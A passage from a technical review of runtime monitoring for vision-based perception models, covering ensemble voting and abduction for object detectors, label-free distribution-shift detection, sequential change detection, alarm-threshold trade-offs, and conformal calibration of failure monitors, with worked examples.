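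In the example with three detectors, a vote that counts non-detection as a vote against an object would keep only the first car. A vote among only the detectors that reported something would keep all four objects and label three correctly. It would mislabel the tree as a vehicle, because without the error rule "vehicle" and "nature" have one vote each and "vehicle" has the higher confidence.

### The same comparison with stronger detectors

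The August 2026 study tested these voting rules separately. Its detectors use a vision transformer that learned general image features before its training on the weather images. Plurality voting takes the most common label among the detectors that reported the object and breaks ties by confidence. Quorum voting also requires that at least four of the six reported it, and strict voting counts silence as a vote. The first column of the table shows F1 on the original outputs, averaged over the 15 sets. The other two come from a test in which Leiva and colleagues corrupted the labels of some objects in a coordinated way, so that several detectors agreed on the same wrong class:

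| Method | No corruption | 40% of objects | 90% of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single detector | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Strict voting | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Quorum voting | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Plurality voting without tie-break | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Plurality voting | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Greedy search with tie-break | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
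| Integer program with tie-break | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Without corruption, plurality voting scored 0.636 and the integer program 0.632. Strict and quorum voting did worse than the average single detector, as majority voting did in the first study. Plurality voting beat the best single detector by about 16%, slightly more than abduction gained in the first study. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having six detectors and keeping what any of them finds. In their supplement, Leiva and colleagues refer to "strong clean-data wins" on the weather images, but their averages show such wins only over single detectors and the stricter kinds of voting.

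Abduction clearly performs best only when labels are corrupted. The integer program took the lead once corruption reached 30% of objects, but it led by only about 0.01 at 40%. At the highest corruption rate, it scored 0.42 and plurality voting scored 0.35. The tie-break accounts for 0.10 of voting's score at that rate, because the corruption produces many ties.

Leiva and colleagues attribute abduction's lead over voting to accepting labels for their consistency instead of counting votes. The error rules may explain more of it. The corruption changed the labels but apparently left the detectors' internal features unchanged, so a car relabelled as a tree still had the features of a car. The label-vector-pool detector checks for this mismatch, and Leiva and colleagues report that it flagged the altered labels in a later test. None of the voting methods, as they describe them, used the error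 rules. Comparing abduction with plurality voting on labels filtered by the error rules would show how much abduction itself contributes.

The result also provides little evidence about natural errors that several detectors share. If snow makes a car look like a bush to all six, their features change along with their labels, and the mismatch may disappear.

### Objects that every detector missed

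All these methods select among existing reports, so none can recover an object that no detector found. Leiva and colleagues calculate the resulting limit, which they call the oracle ceiling. The oracle recall R is the share of real objects that at least one detector reported with the right label. A perfect selector would find all of these and make no false detections, so its F1 would be

2R ÷ (1 + R).

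If half the objects have a correct label from at least one detector, no selection method can have an F1 above 0.67. On the sets that Leiva and colleagues plotted, plurality voting and abduction both came close to the limit for each set, which helps explain why they scored almost the same. On the hardest set, both had an F1 of 0.34. If that were exactly the limit, R would be about 0.2, so all six detectors would have missed or mislabelled the same four of every five objects.

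To raise the limit on what a group of detectors can find, the detectors must fail on different objects. Nagao and Machida (2026) measured this in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, using 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They calculated the average share of an image's objects and detections that every detector in a group got wrong. The share was 19% for YOLOv8n alone. Adding its close relative YOLOv5n reduced it only to 16%, while adding FCOS, which has a different design, reduced it to 8%. The six weather detectors share one architecture and were trained on data from the same simulated city, so a more varied group might find more.

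Even when models share few errors, combining them can give worse results than using one alone. In Nagao and Machida's test, the proportion of shared errors fell to 4% with five different detectors, but the best of three voting rules reached a mean average precision of only 0.563, below the 0.588 that one of the detectors scored alone.

Lowering the newer detectors' confidence threshold below 0.7 could also raise the ceiling, but it would let through more boxes that match no object.

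### Phantom boxes

Leiva and colleagues removed such boxes from the weather images before applying abduction, so the August study can't show how they would affect the results. In a real deployment, only the error rules could remove them. A phantom that only one detector reports conflicts with nothing, and keeping it adds one to the number of labels that the program maximises. Phantoms can even lead the program to choose the wrong label for a real object, as the two imaginary trees in the example showed.

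Removing phantoms also makes strict and quorum voting look worse than they are. These rules suppress boxes that most detectors don't confirm, but lose real objects as a result. The test had already deleted the phantoms, which are the boxes these rules are best at suppressing.

Both studies also used the true labels to determine which boxes from different detectors showed the same object. A deployed system has to match the boxes by overlap alone. Two detectors may draw different boxes around a car half hidden by snow, and the system may then count the car as two objects and fail to detect any conflict between their labels. Future tests should include both problems.

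### Colour and infrared detectors

A smaller test on real drone images did count the phantoms. Leiva and colleagues trained one detector on colour images and another on infrared images of the same scenes. They then ran both on 250 colour and 250 infrared images from different places. The precision and recall they report imply the following counts per 1,000 real vehicles:

| Method | Correct reports | Wrong reports | F1 |
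|---|---|---|---|
| Colour detector | 514 | 97 | 0.638 |
| Infrared detector | 558 | 83 | 0.680 |
| Both must agree (quorum) | 484 | 19 | 0.644 |
| Plurality voting | 588 | 161 | 0.672 |
| Integer program or greedy search | 584 | 153 | 0.672 |

Abduction did no better than voting, and neither beat the infrared detector alone. Plurality voting produced 30 more correct reports than that detector, but also 78 more wrong ones. The two detectors' wrong reports mostly did not overlap, so combining their lists kept nearly all of them.

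Leiva and colleagues attribute the null result to a lack of conflicts for abduction to resolve, since the two detectors gave the same object different labels in only about 0.02% of cases. Corrupting the labels created conflicts, and at the highest corruption rate the integer program scored 0.395, the greedy search 0.410 and plurality voting 0.376. Neither detector learned to recognise vans or freight cars, which were rare in the training images, so no combination of the two could find them.

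This test is the better guide to what an operator can expect, because the phantoms remained and the images were real. But it used only two detectors, so it can't show whether six would have done better.

### Do the cues matter?

Hand-written and learned cues led to almost the same final F1, although they agreed on only 4.7% of the flagged boxes on mixed set 1. This could happen if neither set of flags had much influence on the result, which is plausible with six detectors. When a rule removes one detector's box, another detector often supplies the same label, so the final output doesn't change.

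Leiva and colleagues also tried flagging a box when either cue flagged it, and only when both did. On the hardest set, the integer program's F1 was 0.342 with the learned cue, 0.344 with the hand-written ones, 0.330 with either and 0.329 with both required. They conclude that extra filtering discards valid predictions. That could explain the lower score with either cue, but not with both required, since requiring both flags fewer boxes than either cue does alone. If the cues overlapped as little on this set as on mixed set 1, requiring both is close to using no rules. The rules would then add little more than 0.01 to F1 on uncorrupted images.

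### Run times

On a server without a graphics processor, the greedy search took between 2 and 20 seconds per test set, or 1.4 to 3.0 milliseconds per detected object. The integer program took between 264 and 349 seconds per set. Much of that is the fixed time needed to start the solver, so the time per object falls from about 0.2 seconds on the smallest set to about 0.05 seconds on the largest.

For an image with 12 objects, the greedy search would therefore take less than 40 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live use, while the integer program could take a second or more. With the newer detectors on uncorrupted images, the integer program's F1 was no higher than the greedy search's. These times cover only the combination step. A drone would also have to run six detectors on every image, as it would for plurality voting.

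## Detecting that the environment has changed without labels

The monitors described so far judge one output, object or scene at a time. An operator also needs to know whether the model has become unreliable across a whole deployment. A stream of images can reveal this even when single images can't, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose 10% of familiar images get a confidence score below 0.6, and 20% of the images from a new town do. One low score is weak evidence of a change, but getting 200 in 1,000 images, when about 100 would be normal, is very unlikely to be chance.

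### Comparing new images with familiar ones

A two-sample test compares a set of familiar images with a set of new ones. Its null hypothesis, the claim that it tries to reject, is that both sets come from the same distribution, p(x) = q(x). Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of this test. Raw pixels have too many dimensions, so most versions first reduce each image to a short list of numbers. The list that worked best overall was the classifier's own softmax output. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions F_p and F_q:

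Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|.

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. With K classes, the alarm sounds if any p-value is below 0.05 ÷ K, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

Across the simulated shifts, this test detected 47% of cases with 50 images, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. Detecting 54% of cases took 20 images for large shifts and 10,000 for small ones.

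The test also detected harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects rotated by 0° to 175° and evaluated it on the same objects rotated by 180° to 355°. The test detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The test even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

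These alarms were statistically correct, but the test, like other shift detectors, responds to changes in the images rather than to the model's errors. With enough images, even a tiny difference becomes significant, so a longer deployment makes an alarm more likely without making failure more likely. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticizes tests on inputs for the same reason. The test can also miss a harmful change, because very different images can produce the same softmax output.

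Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones with a few labels. They train a second classifier to separate new images from familiar ones, and a person labels the images it most confidently classifies as new. If the original model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. This required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But the labelled images are the most unusual ones, so the model's accuracy on them may be much lower than its accuracy across the whole deployment.

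### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate the accuracy itself. In their method, average thresholded confidence, the developer picks a threshold *t* so that the share of held-out familiar images with confidence scores below *t* equals the model's error rate on those images. The share of images scoring below *t* in the new environment is then the estimated error rate there.

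Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 familiar images right, and 100 of the 1,000 score below 0.62. The threshold is then 0.62, because the number of images scoring below it equals the number of errors. If 240 of 1,000 images from a new town score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy there is 76%.

The method counts every image below the threshold as wrong and every image above it as right. Neither is true of each image, but the estimate is exact if the two kinds of mistake cancel out, meaning that as many images are right below the threshold as are wrong above it:

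| 1,000 images from | Below, wrong | Below, right | Above, wrong | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar town | 60 | 40 | 40 | 90% | 90% |
| A new town in fog | 150 | 90 | 90 | 76% | 76% |
| A new town in snow | 150 | 90 | 190 | 76% | 66% |

In the last row, the classifier confidently labels 100 snow-covered cars "nature". They score above the threshold, so the estimate doesn't move.

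Garg and colleagues measured the average gap between estimated and true accuracy. The table gives it in percentage points, next to two simpler estimates, the model's average confidence and the rate at which two separately trained models agree:

| Change | Average confidence | Agreement of two models | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
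| Satellite images, natural shift | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar kinds in altered images | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds within known classes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds within known classes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

An error of one to three points is good enough for most deployment decisions, but 18 points is too much. The larger error matters for drones because they meet new kinds of familiar things in a new country.

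### Agreement-on-the-line

Agreement between models becomes more useful when a developer has several of them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a regularity in neural networks. If one plots each network's accuracy on new images against its accuracy on familiar ones, the points often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The second line needs no labels, so a developer can fit it and use it to predict accuracy. In a simplified case, if the line is

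agreement on new images = 1.2 × agreement on familiar images − 0.30,

a network with 90% accuracy on familiar images should have about 1.2 × 0.90 − 0.30 = 78% on the new ones.

A developer can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line. If they don't, the estimate isn't trustworthy. The paper does not claim that the pattern is universal, and passing the check doesn't prove that the two lines coincide, because the networks still agree if snow makes every one of them misclassify a car as a bush.

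Both methods were built for classifiers. If they were applied to an object detector's boxes, they could at best estimate precision, because they can't count the objects the detector misses.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Even with unlimited labelled data from the familiar environment and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one, a method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new environment only if its assumptions about the shift also determine p(y|x) there, where p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given image.

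A small example shows why. In a familiar town, half of the objects are vehicles and half are bushes. Of the vehicles, 90% look boxy, and so do 30% of the bushes. A model labels every boxy object "vehicle" and everything else "nature", and is right 80% of the time. In a new town, 84% of the objects look boxy. Two explanations fit:

- The town has more vehicles, but vehicles and bushes look as they did before. Vehicles must then make up 90% of the objects, and the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.
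- Boxy objects are more common, but a boxy object is still a vehicle 75% of the time, as in the familiar town, and any other object is still a bush 87.5% of the time. The accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and is wrong in at least one. If neither explanation holds, the accuracy could be anything. A reliable estimate therefore requires some labels, however many unlabelled images are available. Labelling 100 randomly chosen images gives a margin of error of about eight points in either direction when the accuracy is near 80%, whatever the shift.

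### Tracking errors as labels arrive

An operator who wants an alarm rather than an estimate of the error rate can test directly for a harmful rise in errors. But she can't just repeat an ordinary test on each new batch, because the risk of a false alarm grows with every repetition. At a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent batches is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

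Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence sequence, a running bound that holds at all times at once with a chosen probability. Their null hypothesis is that the model's average error since the start of monitoring never exceeds its familiar error rate plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The monitor computes an upper bound on the familiar error rate once and updates a lower bound on the new one as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

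lower bound on new error > upper bound on familiar error + tolerance.

The test needs labels, though they may come late, and it assumes independent samples. The shift can take any form. In experiments with altered handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image was the only change that consistently did harm, although it looks the mildest to a person. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a similar hypothesis and supplements scarce labels with predicted ones.

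*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets instead of bounds. For each new labelled sample, the monitor calculates a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of familiar samples on which the model's error was at least as large. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against this even spread, for example by multiplying its wealth by 1.5 − p after each sample. This multiplier averages 1 if nothing has changed, but if every p-value were 0.2, the wealth would pass 100 after 18 samples. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches *c* if nothing has changed is at most 1/*c*.

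An unweighted version of this test raises alarms on harmless changes, as two-sample tests do. WATCH therefore estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and weights the familiar samples to match. Its null hypothesis is that the inputs have shifted only as estimated and that the labels for a given input have not changed. On CIFAR-10 images, WATCH adapted to mild brightening without raising an alarm, but it raised one when the brightening was severe.

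On three tabular datasets, WATCH detected harmful changes three to five times faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. This is probably partly because WATCH has an easier task. It can count any departure from the null hypothesis as evidence of change, even one that makes the errors smaller, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method recorded only whether each prediction interval missed the true value.

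### Testing for harm without labels

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, which tests whether new images can be classified in more than one way consistent with the training data. Detectron trains new classifiers to match the labels on the original training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on a small batch of new images. Matching the training labels takes priority because each disagreement has a weight of only 1/(n + 1) for a batch of *n* images, so all the disagreements together count for less than one training label. If the training data determine how to classify the new images, it is hard for the classifiers to disagree with the deployed model. The null hypothesis is that they disagree no more often on the new batch than on familiar batches of the same size.

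Detectron works with very few images. On tissue slides from a new hospital, it raised an alarm for 97% of batches of ten images, compared with 16% for the softmax-based two-sample test. But all three datasets contained harmful shifts, so the results don't show whether Detectron avoids raising an alarm when a shift is harmless. Its theorem proves only that extra disagreement implies a shift in the inputs. Detectron also needs the training data and trains new networks for every batch.

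D3M, the successor introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), removes both burdens. It gives the model a last layer that can produce many slightly different predictions for the same image. For each batch, the monitor samples a set of these predictions and takes the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model's usual answers. It needs no training data once deployed, and it raised few alarms on hospital records where the model's performance barely changed.

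Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M's catch rates as comparable to Detectron's, but they allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron scores in their table are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. They also left out Detectron's stronger variant, which measures entropy instead of disagreement. On heart-disease data, that variant caught every batch of 50, while D3M caught 69% on average and varied widely between runs.

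Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's method by replacing the labels with an error predictor that flags outputs likely to have a large error. The monitor then subtracts the share of outputs that the predictor flagged wrongly on familiar data:

share of large errors ≥ share flagged now − share flagged wrongly on familiar data.

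The alarm sounds if this lower limit, minus a statistical margin, exceeds the share of large errors in the familiar environment. The guarantee assumes that wrong flags do not become more common. Suppose that in the familiar environment 10% of outputs have large errors, and the predictor flags 7% of outputs correctly and 2% wrongly. In fog it flags 20%, so the monitor subtracts 2% and puts the lower limit at 18%. But if wrong flags have risen to 12% of outputs, the true share of large errors could still be 10%, and the alarm would be false. The image check on the runway detector failed in much the same way in fog.

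Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption failed only slightly in their tests, most of which used tabular data. On census data, the method caught 48% of harmful shifts, while averaging the predicted errors caught 1%. These results come from a more sensitive variant of the test, whose guarantee covers only the large errors that the predictor flags. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) develops a label-free alarm for models that keep adapting while in use.

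The tests compare as follows. The catch rates for Detectron and D3M come from two image datasets, and the delays for the first two tests from the comparison by Prinster and colleagues:

| Test | Needs labels in use | Main assumption | False-alarm guarantee | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | Independent samples | At most a chosen chance of ever raising one (1% here) | 537 to 803 samples |
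| WATCH | Yes | The estimated input shift is accurate | At most 1/c of ever raising one (1% here) | 116 to 190 samples |
| Detectron | No | The correct label for a given input stays the same | 5% per batch | 37% to 97% caught from 10 images, 83% to 96% from 50 |
| D3M | No | Harm shows up as disagreement | 10% per batch | 40% to 89% caught from 10 images, 74% to 99% from 50 |
| Amoukou and colleagues | No | Wrong flags do not become more common | At most a chosen chance of ever raising one | 427 samples, for the shifts it caught |

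### Delay against false alarms

Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second, and the model's error rate rises from 5% to 15%. To get the best possible case, assume that the frames are independent and that the monitor learns at once whether each output was wrong. An error is three times as likely after the change as before (0.15 ÷ 0.05), and a correct output is slightly less likely (0.85 ÷ 0.95). The monitor multiplies these ratios together frame by frame. After the change, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of

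0.15 × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.05) + 0.85 × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.95) = 0.070

per frame. Since the change could come at any time, the monitor starts a new product at every frame and raises an alarm when the sum of all the products reaches *c*. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which Prinster and colleagues also apply to their bets. The average time to a false alarm is then at least *c* frames, and the delay after a real change is about ln(c) ÷ 0.070 frames:

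| False alarms, at most | c | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One a minute | 600 | 9 seconds |
| One an hour | 36,000 | 15 seconds |
| One a day | 864,000 | 19 seconds |
| One a year | 315 million | 28 seconds |

Reducing false alarms from one a minute to one a day, a factor of 1,440, therefore only about doubles the detection delay. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rose to 7% instead of 15%, the delay at one false alarm an hour would be more than four and a half minutes, even with a test tuned to a 7% error rate. The delay bounds in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) and *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also grow as the change gets smaller.

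A test that averages over all data since the monitor started can take far longer to detect a change. If the camera has run for an hour at 5% and the rate then rises to 15%, the running average takes another hour to reach 10%, the limit under a five-point tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, starting a new test at every time step. Another is to use only a recent window of data. In *Deciding When to Decide* (2026), the delay after an abrupt change is, with enough data, at most about the width of the window plus the interval between reviews. For a window of 300 frames reviewed every 100 frames, that is 400 frames, or 40 seconds.

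### When frames resemble each other

Consecutive video frames break the independence assumption, which greatly increases false alarms. Suppose the errors that make up the familiar 5% rate come in bursts, with the detector missing one pedestrian for a full second in every 20. The ten errors in that second multiply the product by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which is above the threshold of 36,000 for one false alarm an hour. The monitor would then raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds, 180 times as often as the guarantee allows.

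Using only one frame every two seconds would avoid this, since no two of those frames fall in the same burst. But the monitor would receive evidence 20 times more slowly, and at a rate of one false alarm an hour, the delay would rise from 15 seconds to about three and a half minutes.

The other tests have the same weakness. Fifty consecutive frames cover five seconds and show one street, while the familiar calibration batches mix images from many streets, so a two-sample test would probably report a shift in almost any short clip. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated streams as an open problem. Prinster and colleagues corrected their theorem by adding the condition that a new sample may depend on which samples came before it but not on their order. Video violates this condition because each frame resembles the one just before it. The delay bound in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential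 Hypothesis Testing* (2026) assumes that data after a change are independent of data before it, but a car's first frame in fog shows nearly the same road as its last clear frame.

### Who can use a late alarm

Even the best case above is too slow for a moving vehicle. A car at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres in 15 seconds, and it may need to brake for the first pedestrian that the detector misses. Smaller batches don't help much, because they lead to frequent false alarms. Detectron can work with ten frames, or one second of video, but at a 5% false-alarm rate per batch it would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, even if the frames were independent and the training took no time. The vehicle needs a monitor that checks each image or object.

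A fleet operator has more time, and its data is better because images from different cars in different places are closer to independent. If reviewers labelled 100 randomly chosen images an hour from the whole fleet, with a threshold set for one false alarm a month, they would detect a rise from 5% to 15% after about 160 images, or a little over an hour and a half. That is too late to help the first car that drives into the snow, but early enough to keep the others out of it or to withdraw a faulty software update.

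A hospital laboratory that scans 50 slides a day could run Detectron every evening and expect a false alarm about every 20 days. A day's delay in detecting a change does little harm if a pathologist still reads every slide, but much more if the model decides which slides a pathologist sees.

A drone operator who arrives somewhere new can test the detector before relying on it. She can fly a first pass in which no decision depends on the detector's output, label a random sample of the images, and let the drone choose its own landing sites only if the detector's error rate on that sample is acceptable.

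## Setting the alarm threshold and responding in time

The best alarm threshold for a monitor that checks every image or object depends on how often the perception model fails, how harmful a missed failure is compared with a needless stop, and what the vehicle can still do when the alarm comes.

### Costs and base rates

If the score is a well-calibrated probability *p* that an output is wrong, an alarm is worthwhile when p × (cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − p) × (cost of a needless stop). The threshold is therefore

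p = cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a miss).

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a needless stop, the alarm should sound at 1%. Few scores stay calibrated in a new place, so developers usually compare measured rates instead. Suppose a drone's detector produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and its monitor has three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarm precision |
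|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 40 | 50 | 55% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Low | 98% | 30% | 2 | 2,970 | 3% |

If 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures, a monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate raises 585 alarms, of which only 90 are real. Most of the alarms are false because correct outputs outnumber failures by 99 to 1. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

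An alarm precision of 15% may still be acceptable. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 30 more failures and adds about 445 false alarms, or 15 per extra failure caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 309 false alarms per extra failure caught. An operator who would accept up to 100 needless stops to avoid one missed failure should therefore choose the middle threshold. In a new town where 20% of outputs are wrong, the same operator should choose the low threshold, because it would add only 12.5 false alarms per extra failure caught if the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

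Training a monitor to make as few errors as possible treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, give an example in which 12.5% of runs fail and the most accurate predictor never predicts a failure. They therefore weight the two kinds of error separately in training.

### Selective prediction

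In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong and rejects the images with the lowest confidence first:

| Images rejected | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 50 | 90% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 80 | 70% | 2.9% |
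| 500 | 90 | 50% | 2.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted images (risk) against the share of images accepted (coverage). In an example with 1,000 images, an operator who can tolerate an error rate of 3% would accept 70% of them and reject 300. Rejecting 500 instead would remove only ten more errors, because the model made most of the remaining ones with high confidence.

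The curve doesn't show what happens to the rejected images. The low risk is real if a person labels them, but if a drone treats them as empty ground, the system still makes errors that the curve doesn't count.

Some networks learn to predict and to reject at the same time. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that this can improve performance on a specific task, but any change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model.

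### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from a small number of recorded failures and limits the chance of missing the next one. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to robot warning systems. In a simple form, it works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate α, here 5%.
2. Collect *n* separate examples of failure, here 39, and record the monitor's score for each.
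3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Suppose they begin 0.12, 0.21, 0.24.
4. Calculate k = α × (n + 1), rounded down. Here that is 0.05 × 40 = 2.
5. Set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, 0.21, and raise an alarm whenever a new score reaches it.

If the next failure comes from the same source as the first 39, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5%. This holds for any perception model and any score, as long as the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 40 is equally likely.

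With fewer than 19 failures, *k* is zero, and the only way to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% is to raise an alarm every time. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 failures were enough for good results. An ordinary test would need 59 failures without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%. The conformal method needs far fewer because its guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With a set of 39 failures, there is a 41% chance that the true miss rate is above 5% and a 9% chance that it is above 10%. Farid and colleagues make the same objection, and many of the thresholds in their simulation exceeded the promised miss rate, although the average did not.

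The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the system gave a warning in 90% to 95% of safe cases. The limit applies to failures overall, not to each condition, so a monitor that misses 5% of all failures may miss a much larger share in rain. Misses may also happen close together, which matters little to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in years, but a company could have many cars miss a hazard on the same day.

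Many robot monitors use successful runs for calibration instead, because failures are dangerous to collect. *SAFE* (2025), a monitor for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, is one example. The guarantee then limits the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. Small samples restrict this guarantee too. With ten successful runs, setting the threshold at the highest score seen guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%, and no finite threshold can guarantee a lower rate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for sample size and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

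### Tests on robots

Luo and colleagues tested a driver alert on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. A model predicted where other road users would go, and the score was based on how close they would come. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within the limit and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. In a robot grasping test, the false-alarm rate on good grasps was 11% with a 5% miss-rate limit and 4% with a 10% limit. Neither test involved a new environment, because Luo and colleagues shuffled the data before dividing it into calibration and test sets.

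When failures are scarce, a method has an advantage if it can use the same ones to build its warning score and to calibrate it. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this with 25 unsafe drone flights, whereas a random forest had to hold back ten of them for calibration. By the ranking argument, the lowest miss limit that can be supported is about 4% with 25 failures and 9% with ten.

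Farid and colleagues wanted a limit that holds with high probability for the one training set a developer has. Their method, based on PAC-Bayes theory, needs more data, and they used 20,000 simulated environments for a drone that avoids obstacles. On 30 real flights, the predictor predicted all 11 collisions and stopped the drone needlessly on three of the other 19 flights. With only 11 collisions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%. The guarantee covers only new obstacle arrangements from the same distribution as the training ones. In one series of 30 real grasps, a predictor trained in simulation was wrong four times (13.3%), slightly above its limit of 13.0%. The excess could be due to chance or to a difference between simulation and reality.

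### When the new failures look different

Suppose the drone with the threshold of 0.21 moves to a snowy region, where its detector confidently labels buried cars as bushes. If half of the failures there score below 0.21, the monitor misses half of them. Nothing in the 39 summer failures could have revealed this. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, include the loss in their formula:

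miss rate ≤ δ + 1 ÷ (n + 1) + TV(P, P′),

where δ is the chosen risk level, *P* and *P′* describe failures in the calibration data and in use, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *P′* give to any event. In the snow, the share of failures scoring below 0.21 rises from 5% to 50%, so TV is at least 0.45 and the formula no longer guarantees a miss rate below 50%. An operator can't calculate TV without knowing what the new failures look like.

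The most reliable remedy is to recalibrate on site. Sinha and colleagues make trial runs with a supervisor who knows the vehicle's true position and triggers the fallback at the first serious perception error. Only that error from each run enters the calibration set, so the similarity of consecutive frames does not distort the calibration. In their simulation of an aircraft taxiing on a runway, calibration took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the perception network. The method still requires a source of true positions and enough real failures.

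A guaranteed limit on false alarms can fail in the same way. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) monitored robots in five tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope, for unfamiliar camera images and unusual uncertainty about the next movement. They set limits on false alarms of between 1% and 10%, but the two kinds of threshold that carried the guarantee gave false alarms on 13% and 16% of successful runs. This was probably because the tests included altered scenes that the robot handled well but the guarantee didn't cover. They also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) gives hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as other reasons why such guarantees may not hold in use.

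Luo and colleagues name conformal methods for non-exchangeable data as future work, and one kind gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. Suppose ten of the 39 failures happened at dusk, including the one that scored 0.12, and the ratio of dusk to daylight images is three times as high in the new town. Each dusk failure then counts three times. The total weight, including the new case, is about 60, and five per cent of that is about 3. The new case and the lowest-scoring failure together weigh at least 4, which is over that limit, so the threshold has to fall from 0.21 to 0.12. Weighting restores the guarantee if only the mix of conditions has changed and the developer knows by how much, but it can't help with snow if none of the 39 failures happened in snow.

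An adaptive version changes the permitted miss rate after each failure:

new α = old α + γ × (target − m),

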